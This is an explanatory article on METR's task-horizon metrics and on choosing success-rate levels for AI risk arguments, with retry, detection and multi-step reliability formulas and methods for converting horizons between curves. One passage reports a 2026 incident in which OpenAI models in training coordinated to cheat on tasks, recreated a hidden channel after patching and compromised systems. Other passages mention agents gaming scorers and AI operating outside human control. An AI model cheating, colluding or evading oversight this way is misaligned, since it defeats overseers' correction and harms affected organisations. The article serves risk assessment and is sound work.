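# Choosing the success-rate level for task-horizon metrics used as risk indicators

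## What a task horizon measures and why it is reported at 50 and 80 percent

A task horizon, also called a time horizon, measures an AI agent's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools such as a command line, which lets it work through a task in many steps. A task's length is its human time, meaning how long a skilled person with little prior context takes to complete it. Agents sometimes fail, so every horizon is stated at a success-rate level. A 50 percent horizon of two hours means that a fitted statistical model predicts the agent will succeed half the time at tasks with a human time of two hours.

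The task horizon comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because models were reaching the top of individual benchmarks ever faster, and the field had no common unit for comparing models as far apart as GPT-2 and o1. They also had risk in mind, writing that sufficiently capable systems could develop weapons autonomously or replicate themselves outside human control, and that many developers had committed to choosing their safeguards according to measured capabilities. People now regularly cite task horizons in arguments about AI risk, most often the 50 percent figure.

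### From timed tasks to a single number

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with instructions and an automatic scorer. The March 2025 paper used 170 of them. Sixty-six were single-step decisions that take a person between one and 30 seconds, 97 came from a broader set called HCAST and take from one minute to about 30 hours, and seven were open-ended machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. For example, a person takes three seconds to pick the shell script out of four file names, a minute to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia, and 56 minutes to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to write custom graphics-processor code that makes a trading simulation run 30 times faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026)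 expanded the collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more.

To get the human times, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is less sensitive to one very slow attempt than an ordinary mean. For some tasks, including most of the longest, METR has only an estimate of the human time.

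The agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. The original paper used about eight runs per task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its measurements, reports that the current procedure uses six. Every run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, a run succeeds when it reaches a threshold that METR sets at human performance. Reviewers also check for runs in which the agent gamed the scorer instead of doing the work.

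Finally, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve for each agent, relating its chance of success to the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic axis every doubling covers the same distance, so the step from one minute to two is as wide as the step from four hours to eight. Human time is a fairly good guide to what is hard for agents. Kwa and colleagues found that its logarithm accounted for about 83 percent of the variation in success rates, averaged over models. But difficulty rises less evenly with human time than the smooth curve suggests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks with 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AIs hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold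 gains.

A task horizon is read off a curve that plots an agent's chance of success against the time a task takes a human. On the curve for GPT-5, which METR measured in August 2025, human time runs from seconds to days. The chance of success is close to 100 percent for tasks of a few seconds, falls as tasks lengthen, most steeply in the middle of the curve, and levels out near zero for the longest tasks. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, which for GPT-5 is 2 hours 17 minutes. The 80 percent horizon, found the same way, is 25 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, relays both figures from METR. They describe one agent and one set of runs.

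### Why 50 percent, and why 80 beside it

Kwa and colleagues defined an "X%" horizon for any success rate, and made 50 percent their main figure. That choice follows partly from their method, which they adapted from item response theory, the branch of psychometrics behind many standardised exams. Item response theory sets a question's difficulty at the point where a test-taker has an even chance of answering it correctly, so fitting this kind of model gives the 50 percent point directly.

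The middle of the curve is also the easiest part to estimate robustly. An agent both succeeds and fails often there, so a few odd results barely change the estimate. Failures are rare near the top of the curve and successes are rare near the bottom, so each of these rare results has a large effect on the estimate.

Kwa and colleagues first computed the 80 percent horizon to check whether the long-run trend depended on their choice of 50 percent. Horizons grew at almost the same pace at both levels, but the 80 percent horizons were much shorter, which the researchers took as a sign that models able to succeed sometimes on difficult tasks could not yet do moderately long ones reliably. Nine months later, in a note for METR, one of the main authors called the 80 percent figure "kind of an afterthought/robustness check" and cautioned against treating the two figures as separate measurements.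 The success curve has only two parameters, so METR does not fit its top and bottom separately, and an agent that gets better at the long tasks it rarely solves can end up with a shorter 80 percent horizon.

METR chose the 50 percent level for statistical convenience and the 80 percent level to test the first. Both are sensible for tracking progress, which was the purpose, but they have no special authority in an argument about danger because neither came from an analysis of the success rate a particular harm would require.

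METR says on its measurements page that it does not report horizons at higher success rates than 80 percent, such as 99 percent, because an accurate figure would need many more tasks, including very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. Results would also depend much more on methodological choices and the occasional broken task. The author's note gives the requirement as about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of human completion time, with well under one percent of them faulty. If faulty tasks capped success rates at 98 percent, even the best model would have an estimated 99 percent horizon of zero. The trends at 50 and 80 percent are so alike that METR expects the true horizon at higher levels to follow a similar one, which is a reasonable extrapolation.

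METR's published questions and answers do not cover success rates below 50 percent. A 10 percent horizon would be of little use to someone deciding whether to hand work to an agent, who would naturally ask about 99 percent. But someone worried about an attacker who can tolerate nine failures would want to know the 10 percent horizon.

### What a horizon does not mean

In a two-hour horizon, the two hours are how long the task takes a human. The most common misreading, which METR rejects, is that the agent can run by itself for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. METR also does not count a series of short tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people or many copies of a model could split them up. METR's idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complicated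 system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

A horizon also does not measure the share of jobs an agent can do. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do a day of anybody's job, in part because the human times are for people new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues tested tasks from METR's own code repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task rated at two hours would take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes. Most jobs are also messier than the tests. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features of messy work, such as real-time coordination or a novel situation, and the average score was 3.2. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than length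 alone would predict.

Reliability is another obstacle to automation. According to the author's note, some work is worth delegating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more, so a 50 percent horizon of a given length doesn't mean that all shorter tasks should be delegated.

The figure does not apply to all intellectual work. METR's follow-up study of other fields found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. For its update of 20 November 2026, METR added tasks that call for judgement, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI in one task, and METR's staff considered none of them useful; in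 another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared 80 percent horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those OpenAI and Google found in their own internal work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which infers a model's horizon from its scores on a different index, so the ratios are a poor guide to how much METR's direct measurements overstate horizons in ordinary work. The direction of the gap agrees with METR's own results on messy tasks.

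A success rate read from the curve is an average over tasks of a given length, and the agent's chance on any particular task may be very different. A 50 percent rate could mean that the agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. According to METR, the truth lies in between. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

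### Horizons at both levels, then and now

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizons. The table compares those now-outdated figures with METR's figures for GPT-5 and for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

| Agent | Measured | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes | about 15 minutes |
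| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

None of these numbers is accurate to the minute. The first two come from the original task collection and the third from the enlarged one. When METR re-estimated GPT-5 on the enlarged collection, its 50 percent horizon was 3 hours 34 minutes. METR attributes such shifts mainly to changes in the tasks and random noise between runs, and in small part to new testing software. In early March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. Two days later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff, gave the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is that wide because few tasks were hard enough for Opus 4.6 to fail. In May METR added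 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November update added tasks far longer than any in the earlier collection. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but gives no success rate. METR's headline figures are 50 percent horizons, so the week is probably a 50 percent horizon too. In the table, the 50 percent horizon is between 4 and 14 times the 80 percent horizon. If GPT-6 Astra falls in the same range, its 80 percent horizon is only about three to ten hours. This is a rough guess from three older agents, but it shows how much readers have to guess when the success rate is missing.

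An agent's horizon is longer at success rates below 50 percent. METR's success curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale of task length, so the ratio of the 20 percent horizon to the 50 percent horizon equals the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon. For GPT-5, as METR measured it in August 2025, the 20 percent horizon is about twelve and a half hours. The same curve therefore supports both the claim that the model is unreliable on tasks over 25 minutes and the claim that it sometimes completes more than a day's work. Which horizon is more relevant depends on how often an agent must succeed for the harm in question to occur, so an argument about harm that cites a horizon has to state the success rate it uses.

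## Working out how often an agent must succeed for a given harm

The right success-rate level for an argument about harm depends on the threat model, meaning the specified path from what an AI system can do to a particular harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists what evaluators should specify about such a path: the harmful outcome, the actor and their existing resources, the bottleneck that the model removes, the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise, and the human and physical constraints that remain. To work out a success rate from this description, an assessor also needs to know how many tries the actor can make, what resources each try takes, whether a failure alerts anyone or prevents further tries, and whether one success is enough or every step must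 succeed.

The required rate can be much lower than someone used to benchmark scores would expect. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack using the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. One model covers ten-person criminal groups that extort smaller companies. The researchers estimated that without AI, such a group makes about 200 attempts a year, about 10 percent succeed technically, and about 30 percent of those victims pay. The overall success rate is therefore 3 percent, or roughly six payments a year. Murray and colleagues found little data on failed attempts, put the plausible range at 75 to 500 attempts a year, and advise against using their exact figures for decisions. But at the same success rate,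 even 75 attempts would yield about two payments.

### When one success is enough

Let p be the per-attempt success rate, and suppose that tries are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chances of the next. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

and the per-attempt rate that produces a given P is

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

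With 10 tries, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success if p, the success rate per try, is 6.7 percent. With 100 tries, 0.69 percent is enough. The table gives the required rate for other cases.

| Number of tries | For a 10 percent chance of at least one success | For a 50 percent chance | For a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
| 10 | 1.0 percent | 6.7 percent | 21 percent |
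| 100 | 0.11 percent | 0.69 percent | 2.3 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.011 percent | 0.069 percent | 0.23 percent |

For ten or more tries, dividing 69 percent by the number of tries gives a good approximation to the even-chance figure.

The choice of P matters about as much as the number of tries, but people often leave it out when they argue about risk. Setting P at 50 percent is only a convention. An attacker might want better odds before starting, and someone responsible for preventing a catastrophe would probably not accept a 50 percent chance of one. With ten tries, lowering the tolerable chance of harm from 50 to 10 percent lowers the relevant success-rate level from 6.7 to 1 percent. An assessor should therefore state both P and n.

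The number of attempts depends partly on who can use the model. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They then multiply the harm due to AI by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through its developer's servers. The factor is lower for a model restricted to trusted users, and can be higher for one with downloadable weights, because anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. Two models with identical success curves may therefore need different success-rate levels if many more potential attackers can use one of them.

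*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that a patient attacker can wait for favourable conditions and learn from failed attempts. An attacker who learns succeeds more often than the formula predicts, and one whose attempts keep failing for the same reason succeeds less often. (The paper calls the period over which an attacker persists a "time horizon", which is unrelated to a task horizon.)

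### What the tries cost

If failed runs have no consequences besides their cost, money may be the main limit on the number of runs. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring the expected cost per success in this situation, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful runs. This equals the average cost of a run divided by the success rate per run.

Irregular measured the cost per success for a leading model of the time on two of its own cyber challenges. On the first, the model succeeded in 1.7 percent of runs at an average of $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. On the second, it succeeded in 4.16 percent of runs at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success. Each success on the second challenge cost about four times as much despite the higher success rate, partly because Irregular allowed ten times as many steps per run. Irregular concludes that evaluators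 should treat a challenge as practically solved when a model has even a slim chance of success at a manageable cost.

The $224 is an average, so an attacker who budgets only that much may still fail. It pays for 58 runs, which at a 1.7 percent success rate give about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. A 50 percent chance takes 41 runs, or about $156, and a 90 percent chance takes 135 runs, or about $514.

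To set a success-rate level, an assessor can divide the actor's budget by the cost of a run to get n, the number of runs the actor can afford. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, has published such costs. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a long run on one of its simulated networks at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two of which are downloadable. A budget of $1,000 buys 11, 21 or 840 runs, so the success rate needed for an even chance of at least one success is 6.1, 3.2 or 0.08 percent. The cheapest model was the least capable of these, so its low price does not make it the most dangerous. But using a single success-rate level for all of them would misrepresent what an attacker with $1,000 needs.

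The per-attempt success rate also depends on how long each run may continue. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. An attacker could instead use the 50 million tokens for 25 short runs, which would have a 72 percent chance of at least one success if they were independent. But about 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, and repeating short runs may achieve nothing on tasks like these. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult challenges the expected cost per success first falls and then rises as runs get longer. The run length with the lowest expected cost seems the natural one for an assessor to use, since an attacker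 who cares about money would look for it too.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. That is close to the $224 per success in Irregular's first case, where the model succeeded less than 2 percent of the time, so an attacker can pay a similar amount per success whether a model always succeeds or rarely does. The Zero Energy result also suggests that low success-rate levels are of limited use as an early warning, because success rates on that network went from zero to 100 percent between one tested model and another, with no measured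 period of rare successes in between.

Irregular recommends its measure mainly for untargeted attacks, in which people with limited resources try many systems and need only some attempts to work. Attackers can often repeat such attempts without consequence, because a failed one may leave the target unchanged and is hard to trace. By contrast, a failed attack on a single guarded target can alert the defenders, lead them to strengthen the system, close that path for good, or have legal or political consequences for the attacker. Irregular says that in such cases a high chance of success within a few tries may matter more than cost.

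It also names other limits. Costs vary between actors, since a sophisticated group may run agents more cheaply than the evaluators did and an unskilled one may pay more. Prices also change over time, so a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year. Tests often leave out the active defences and monitoring of live systems, which affect both the chance of success and its cost. Another limit, not on its list, is that the measure is undefined when a model never succeeds. For those cases Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 is much stronger evidence of inability than one abandoned after $2.

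Irregular sells AI security evaluation, and *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular has a commercial interest in the view that evaluators should spend more on finding rare successes. The arithmetic is sound regardless, but the two measured cases deserve a little more caution because they come from private challenges and Irregular chose which ones to publish.

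### When a failure can end the effort

Many efforts fall between unlimited retries and a single chance. Let d be the probability that a failed try ends the effort, for example because someone notices it and closes the path. The attacker succeeds on the first try with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) the try fails but the attacker can go on, and is then back in the starting position. If S is the chance of eventual success, then

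S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

which gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With a per-attempt success rate of 5 percent, the attacker eventually succeeds about 34 percent of the time if each failure has a 10 percent chance of ending the effort, and 84 percent of the time if that chance is 1 percent. When every failure ends the effort, d is 1 and S equals p. The formula puts no other limit on the number of tries, so an attacker who also runs out of money or time will succeed less often.

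The success rate required for an even chance is d / (1 + d). It rises quickly as failures become more dangerous to the attacker, and even faster if the attacker wants to be fairly sure of success.

| Chance that a failure ends the effort | Rate needed for an even chance of eventual success | Rate needed for a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.0 percent | 8.3 percent |
| 10 percent | 9.1 percent | 47 percent |
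| 50 percent | 33 percent | 82 percent |
| 100 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |

It is harder to estimate d than p. AISI said in mid-2026 that its simulated networks lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts, so success rates on them contain almost no information about d. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* has some evidence on a related skill, evasion. It reports average success rates on short evasion tasks of 52 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was much larger on long attack scenarios, where Astra averaged 59 percent and Sol 27 percent. If this pattern holds outside the tests, p has been rising faster than d has been falling, and an assessor who treated every improvement in success rate as an equal improvement in stealth would overstate the danger to guarded targets.

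But detection does not always end an effort. CSIS describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating on tasks. According to one timeline, OpenAI discovered the coordination after it caused an outage, patched the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training. Within days the agents had recreated their communication channel, which they later used while compromising systems at OpenAI and another AI company, Hugging Face. An estimate of d therefore has to multiply the chance that someone notices a failure by the chance that the response stops further tries. If defenders notice half of all failures but stop only a fifth of the efforts they notice, d is 10 percent.

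### When every step must hold

Some harms require an agent to succeed at every step in a series. If there are m steps and the agent succeeds at each independently with probability p, its chance of completing the series is p^m. To have a 50 percent chance of completing 10 steps, it must be 93.3 percent reliable at each step, and for 100 steps it must be 99.3 percent reliable. An agent that is 80 percent reliable at each step would complete 10 steps about 11 percent of the time, and one that is 50 percent reliable would do so about once in a thousand attempts.

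This is the same calculation as for repeated tries, with success and failure exchanged. A 6.7 percent success rate per try gives an attacker an even chance of at least one success in ten tries, so a 6.7 percent failure rate per step gives an agent an even chance of completing all ten steps of a task.

When a harm requires several steps to succeed, the overall chance of success can be low even if each step is fairly reliable. Murray and colleagues estimated that, without AI, three of the stages in their extortion scenario succeed 70, 65 and 80 percent of the time. The chance that all three succeed is 36 percent, before counting the other stages. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) found that each model it tested had an 80 to 87 percent chance of getting the next question right, but that the chance of an unbroken run of right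 answers dropped sharply as the run got longer. At those rates, the formula gives an 11 to 25 percent chance of ten right answers in a row.

Being able to retry steps greatly lowers the success rate an agent needs. If an agent can try each of ten steps three times before the whole effort fails, it needs a success rate of only 59 percent per try to have an even chance of completing all ten, compared with 93.3 percent without retries. So having many steps does not by itself show that a plan needs a high success-rate level, because that depends on how many of the steps the agent must get right on the first try.

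An assessor can also set the requirement too high by counting an attack's steps twice. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. If the steps are equally difficult and independent, an agent that completes the whole attack half the time succeeds at each step about 98 percent of the time. An assessor could therefore require a 50 percent horizon of 20 hours, or a 98 percent horizon of about 38 minutes, the average length of a step. Requiring a 98 percent horizon of 20 hours would count the steps twice, because the success rate on the whole attack already reflects the need to get through every step. High levels are appropriate for a long task only when the agent must complete several such tasks without a failure.

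Sustained operation is the clearest example, and METR also judges that an AI system maintaining itself would need high reliability. Suppose a system operating outside human control faces one critical task a day. If any failure ends its operation, it needs a 99.8 percent success rate on those tasks to have an even chance of lasting a year. If it can recover from nine failures in ten, it needs only 98.1 percent. A threat model for sustained operation should therefore specify which failures the system could survive, since in this example that changes the tolerable failure rate by a factor of ten.

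### Levels for five kinds of harm

When attackers can strike many targets, harm grows with the number of successes, so the chance of at least one success is a poor measure of its size. An attack pays for itself when the success rate per attempt is higher than the cost of an attempt divided by the value of a success to the attacker. If an attempt costs $40 and a success is worth $4,000, the break-even rate is 1 percent. The cost should include people's time, which can easily exceed the price of running a model. Murray and colleagues estimated that an attempt in their extortion scenario takes four to five person-days on average without AI. An agent that needed no supervision would remove most of that cost and lower the break-even rate accordingly.

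Large-scale research automation, where AI agents do much of the work of developing better AI, has no single harmful event from which to derive a required success rate. Anterola and colleagues do not model a path to harm for it. They instead propose measuring AI progress, establishing its usual rate, and checking whether a new model breaks the trend. A success-rate level can still help in judging when giving research tasks to agents becomes worthwhile. If an agent's attempt, including the work of checking the result, costs a tenth as much as having a person do the task, delegation saves money at any success rate above 10 percent. This assumes that checking catches the failures. Where it doesn't, mistakes pass into later work, and the research begins to depend on every step being correct. The required rate may then approach the 98 percent that METR mentioned for some delegated work.

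The ranges in the table below are judgements, rounded from these calculations. For harms that depend on a single overall outcome, they assume that the actor needs at least a 50 percent chance of success. An assessor who considers a smaller chance of harm intolerable should use a lower level. For example, if a 10 percent chance is intolerable, the level for a single-chance harm should be 10 percent.

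| Kind of harm | What it requires | Range of levels | What would change the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off harm with cheap, unnoticed failures | One success in roughly 7 to 70 tries | 1 to 10 percent | More tries lower it; a risk of detection raises it |
| Repeated harm against many targets | Enough successes to repay the cost of all tries | 0.1 to 10 percent | Cheaper runs and less human labour lower it |
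| Single-chance harm | Success on the first try | 50 to 90 percent | It falls if some failures leave the path open |
| Sustained operation | Success at every critical task over a long period | 93 to 99.8 percent | It falls if the system can recover from failures |
| Large-scale research automation | Useful results at a lower cost than human work | 10 to 50 percent where checking is cheap and reliable; 80 to 98 percent where errors go unnoticed | Better automatic checks lower it |

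## Calculating the horizon at a level other than 50 percent

METR publishes horizons only at 50 and 80 percent, so an assessor whose threat model requires a 10 percent level has to calculate that horizon. The two published figures are enough to calculate it if the success curve has the shape METR assumes.

### Using METR's curve

Let t be a task's human time, h the agent's 50 percent horizon, and b the slope, which describes how steeply the success curve falls as tasks lengthen. The logistic curve that METR fits to each agent can be written as

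p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success. A task exactly as long as the 50 percent horizon makes t/h equal to 1 and p equal to one half, as it should. Solving for t gives the horizon at any level p:

H(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

The quantity 1/p − 1 is the odds against success, which are 1 at the 50 percent level, 9 at 10 percent and 99 at 1 percent. At 80 percent they are one quarter, so the 80 percent horizon equals h × (1/4)^(1/b). Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives the slope:

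b = ln 4 / ln(h / H(80%))

For example, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that METR added to its measurements in April 2026, has a 50 percent horizon of 5 hours 42 minutes (342 minutes) and an 80 percent horizon of 54 minutes. The ratio of the two is 6.33, so b is ln 4 / ln 6.33 = 1.386 / 1.846 = 0.751. The 10 percent horizon is then 342 × 9^(1/0.751) minutes, or about 106 hours. The 1 percent horizon is about 2,590 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and the 99 percent horizon is 45 seconds. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, but the same method works for any agent with two published horizons.

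The horizon at another level can be calculated from the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons, without using the slope. It equals the 50 percent horizon multiplied by (50 percent horizon ÷ 80 percent horizon) raised to an exponent that depends on the level. The exponent is 1 for the 20 percent horizon, 1.58 for 10 percent, 2.12 for 5 percent and 3.31 for 1 percent. A level above 50 percent has the negative of the exponent for the level equally far below 50 percent, so the exponent for 99 percent is −3.31.

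Epoch AI, a research group, made a rougher version of this calculation in 2025. Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent multiplies the odds of success by four, and it shortened the best model's horizon at the time by about the same factor. Raising it from 50 to 99 percent multiplies the odds by about a hundred, so a one-hour horizon should shrink to less than a minute. This estimate is accurate only when the slope is close to 1. For GPT-5.4, going from 50 to 99 percent divides the horizon by about 450.

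The calculation raises a ratio to a power, so it magnifies any error in the published figures. The curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 17 percent, to 11 hours 59 minutes, and raised its 80 percent horizon by 11 percent, to 1 hour 10 minutes. The 10 percent horizon calculated from these figures fell by almost half, from 930 hours to 481.

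The slope can reverse a comparison between two agents. METR's published horizons for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are 5 hours 50 minutes at 50 percent and 1 hour 30 minutes at 80 percent, both longer than those for GPT-5.4. But Gemini's curve is steeper, and its calculated 10 percent horizon is 50 hours, less than half of GPT-5.4's. Someone worried about an attacker who needs one success in many tries would therefore consider GPT-5.4 more dangerous.

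A reversal like this is hard to interpret. Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's original paper, has called the 20 and 80 percent horizons "kind of fake" because the curve has too few parameters to fit them separately. Progress on long tasks can lower the 80 percent horizon by making the curve shallower. Failing a few easy tasks also makes the curve shallower, which lengthens the 10 percent horizon even if the agent completes no more long tasks. METR has found that failures on very short tasks distort its curves in this way. GPT-5.4's apparent lead at 10 percent could therefore come from more successes on long tasks or more failures on short ones. An assessor can't tell which from the published horizons and would have to look at the individual runs.

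### Curves with a constant or falling hazard

METR's curve is one of several that fit the data about equally well. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler one with a single parameter. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, borrowed it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Ord suggested that an agent's hazard is constant for each minute of human time, as it is for a radioactive atom waiting to decay. The success rate then halves whenever the task gets longer by h, the 50 percent horizon:

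p = 2^(−t/h)

and the horizon at any level is

H(p) = h × log₂(1/p)

One reason to expect such a curve is that a long task may consist of many steps, and failing any one of them can end the attempt. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for a series of steps that must all succeed, except that human time replaces the number of steps. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes one-day tasks 50 percent of the time would complete two-day tasks 25 percent of the time.

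Ord drew constant-hazard curves over METR's results for six agents and judged by eye that they fitted roughly as well as the logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He called for a formal test. If the hazard were constant, every agent's 80 percent horizon would be 0.32 times its 50 percent horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, was 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Some later agents are further from 0.32, with ratios of 0.16 for GPT-5.4 and 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.6.

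People did not fit the curve well either. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20 percent of the time on tasks of 12 hours. A constant hazard would put their success rate at 12 hours at about 0.4 percent. (Ord's paper gives 6.25 percent because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, when it should square it.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, or that the data mixed people of different ability.

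In January 2026 Gus Hamilton tested the idea on METR's data with the Weibull curve, which has a second parameter, k, that lets the hazard change as a task goes on:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's curve. When k is below 1, the hazard falls over time, so the further an agent gets into a task, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. With a k of 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed human time doubles. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and a k of about 0.37 for people.

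The result persuaded Ord to give up the constant-hazard curve in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The Weibull curve has an extra parameter, k, so it will always fit at least as well, and a better fit alone would have been weak evidence. Ord was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. Ord now recommends the Weibull curve over the constant-hazard one for estimating a 99 or 10 percent horizon.

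Two published horizons also fix a Weibull curve. Its horizon at any level is

H(p) = h × (log₂(1/p))^(1/k)

and k is 1.133 divided by ln(h / H(80%)). For GPT-5.4 this gives a k of 0.61. The table compares the horizons of GPT-5.4 on all three curves.

| Success-rate level | METR's logistic curve | Weibull curve | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 45 seconds | 21 seconds | 5 minutes |
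| 80 percent | 54 minutes | 54 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 50 percent | 5 hours 42 minutes | 5 hours 42 minutes | 5 hours 42 minutes |
| 20 percent | 36 hours | 22 hours | 13 hours |
| 10 percent | 106 hours | 40 hours | 19 hours |
| 1 percent | 2,590 hours | 125 hours | 38 hours |

METR's logistic curve and the Weibull curve agree exactly at both levels that METR publishes, but the logistic horizon is 2.6 times as long as the Weibull horizon at 10 percent and about 21 times as long at 1 percent. The constant-hazard curve differs from METR's by a factor of two at 80 percent and by a factor of 68 at 1 percent. Under a constant hazard, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so going from the 10 percent to the 1 percent level only doubles the horizon, whereas on METR's curve it makes the horizon 24 times as long.

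The data do little to settle which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic for another seven, with a slight overall advantage for the logistic. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before considering the data, but concludes that horizons at very high success rates are deeply uncertain. The curves may also disagree more at those rates than the table suggests, because METR reads its 80 percent horizon off a logistic curve, and a Weibull curve fitted directly to the runs need not pass through that point. From Hamilton's direct fits, Ord puts the Weibull 99 percent horizon at one twentieth of the logistic one, compared with a little under half in the table.

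For a threat model based on a 10 percent horizon, it seems best to quote the logistic and Weibull figures as a range, which for GPT-5.4 is 40 to 106 hours. If there is room for only one figure, the logistic is the more cautious choice for estimating danger because it gives the longer horizon. At a 1 percent level, the range is so wide that it reflects the choice of curve more than the agent's ability.

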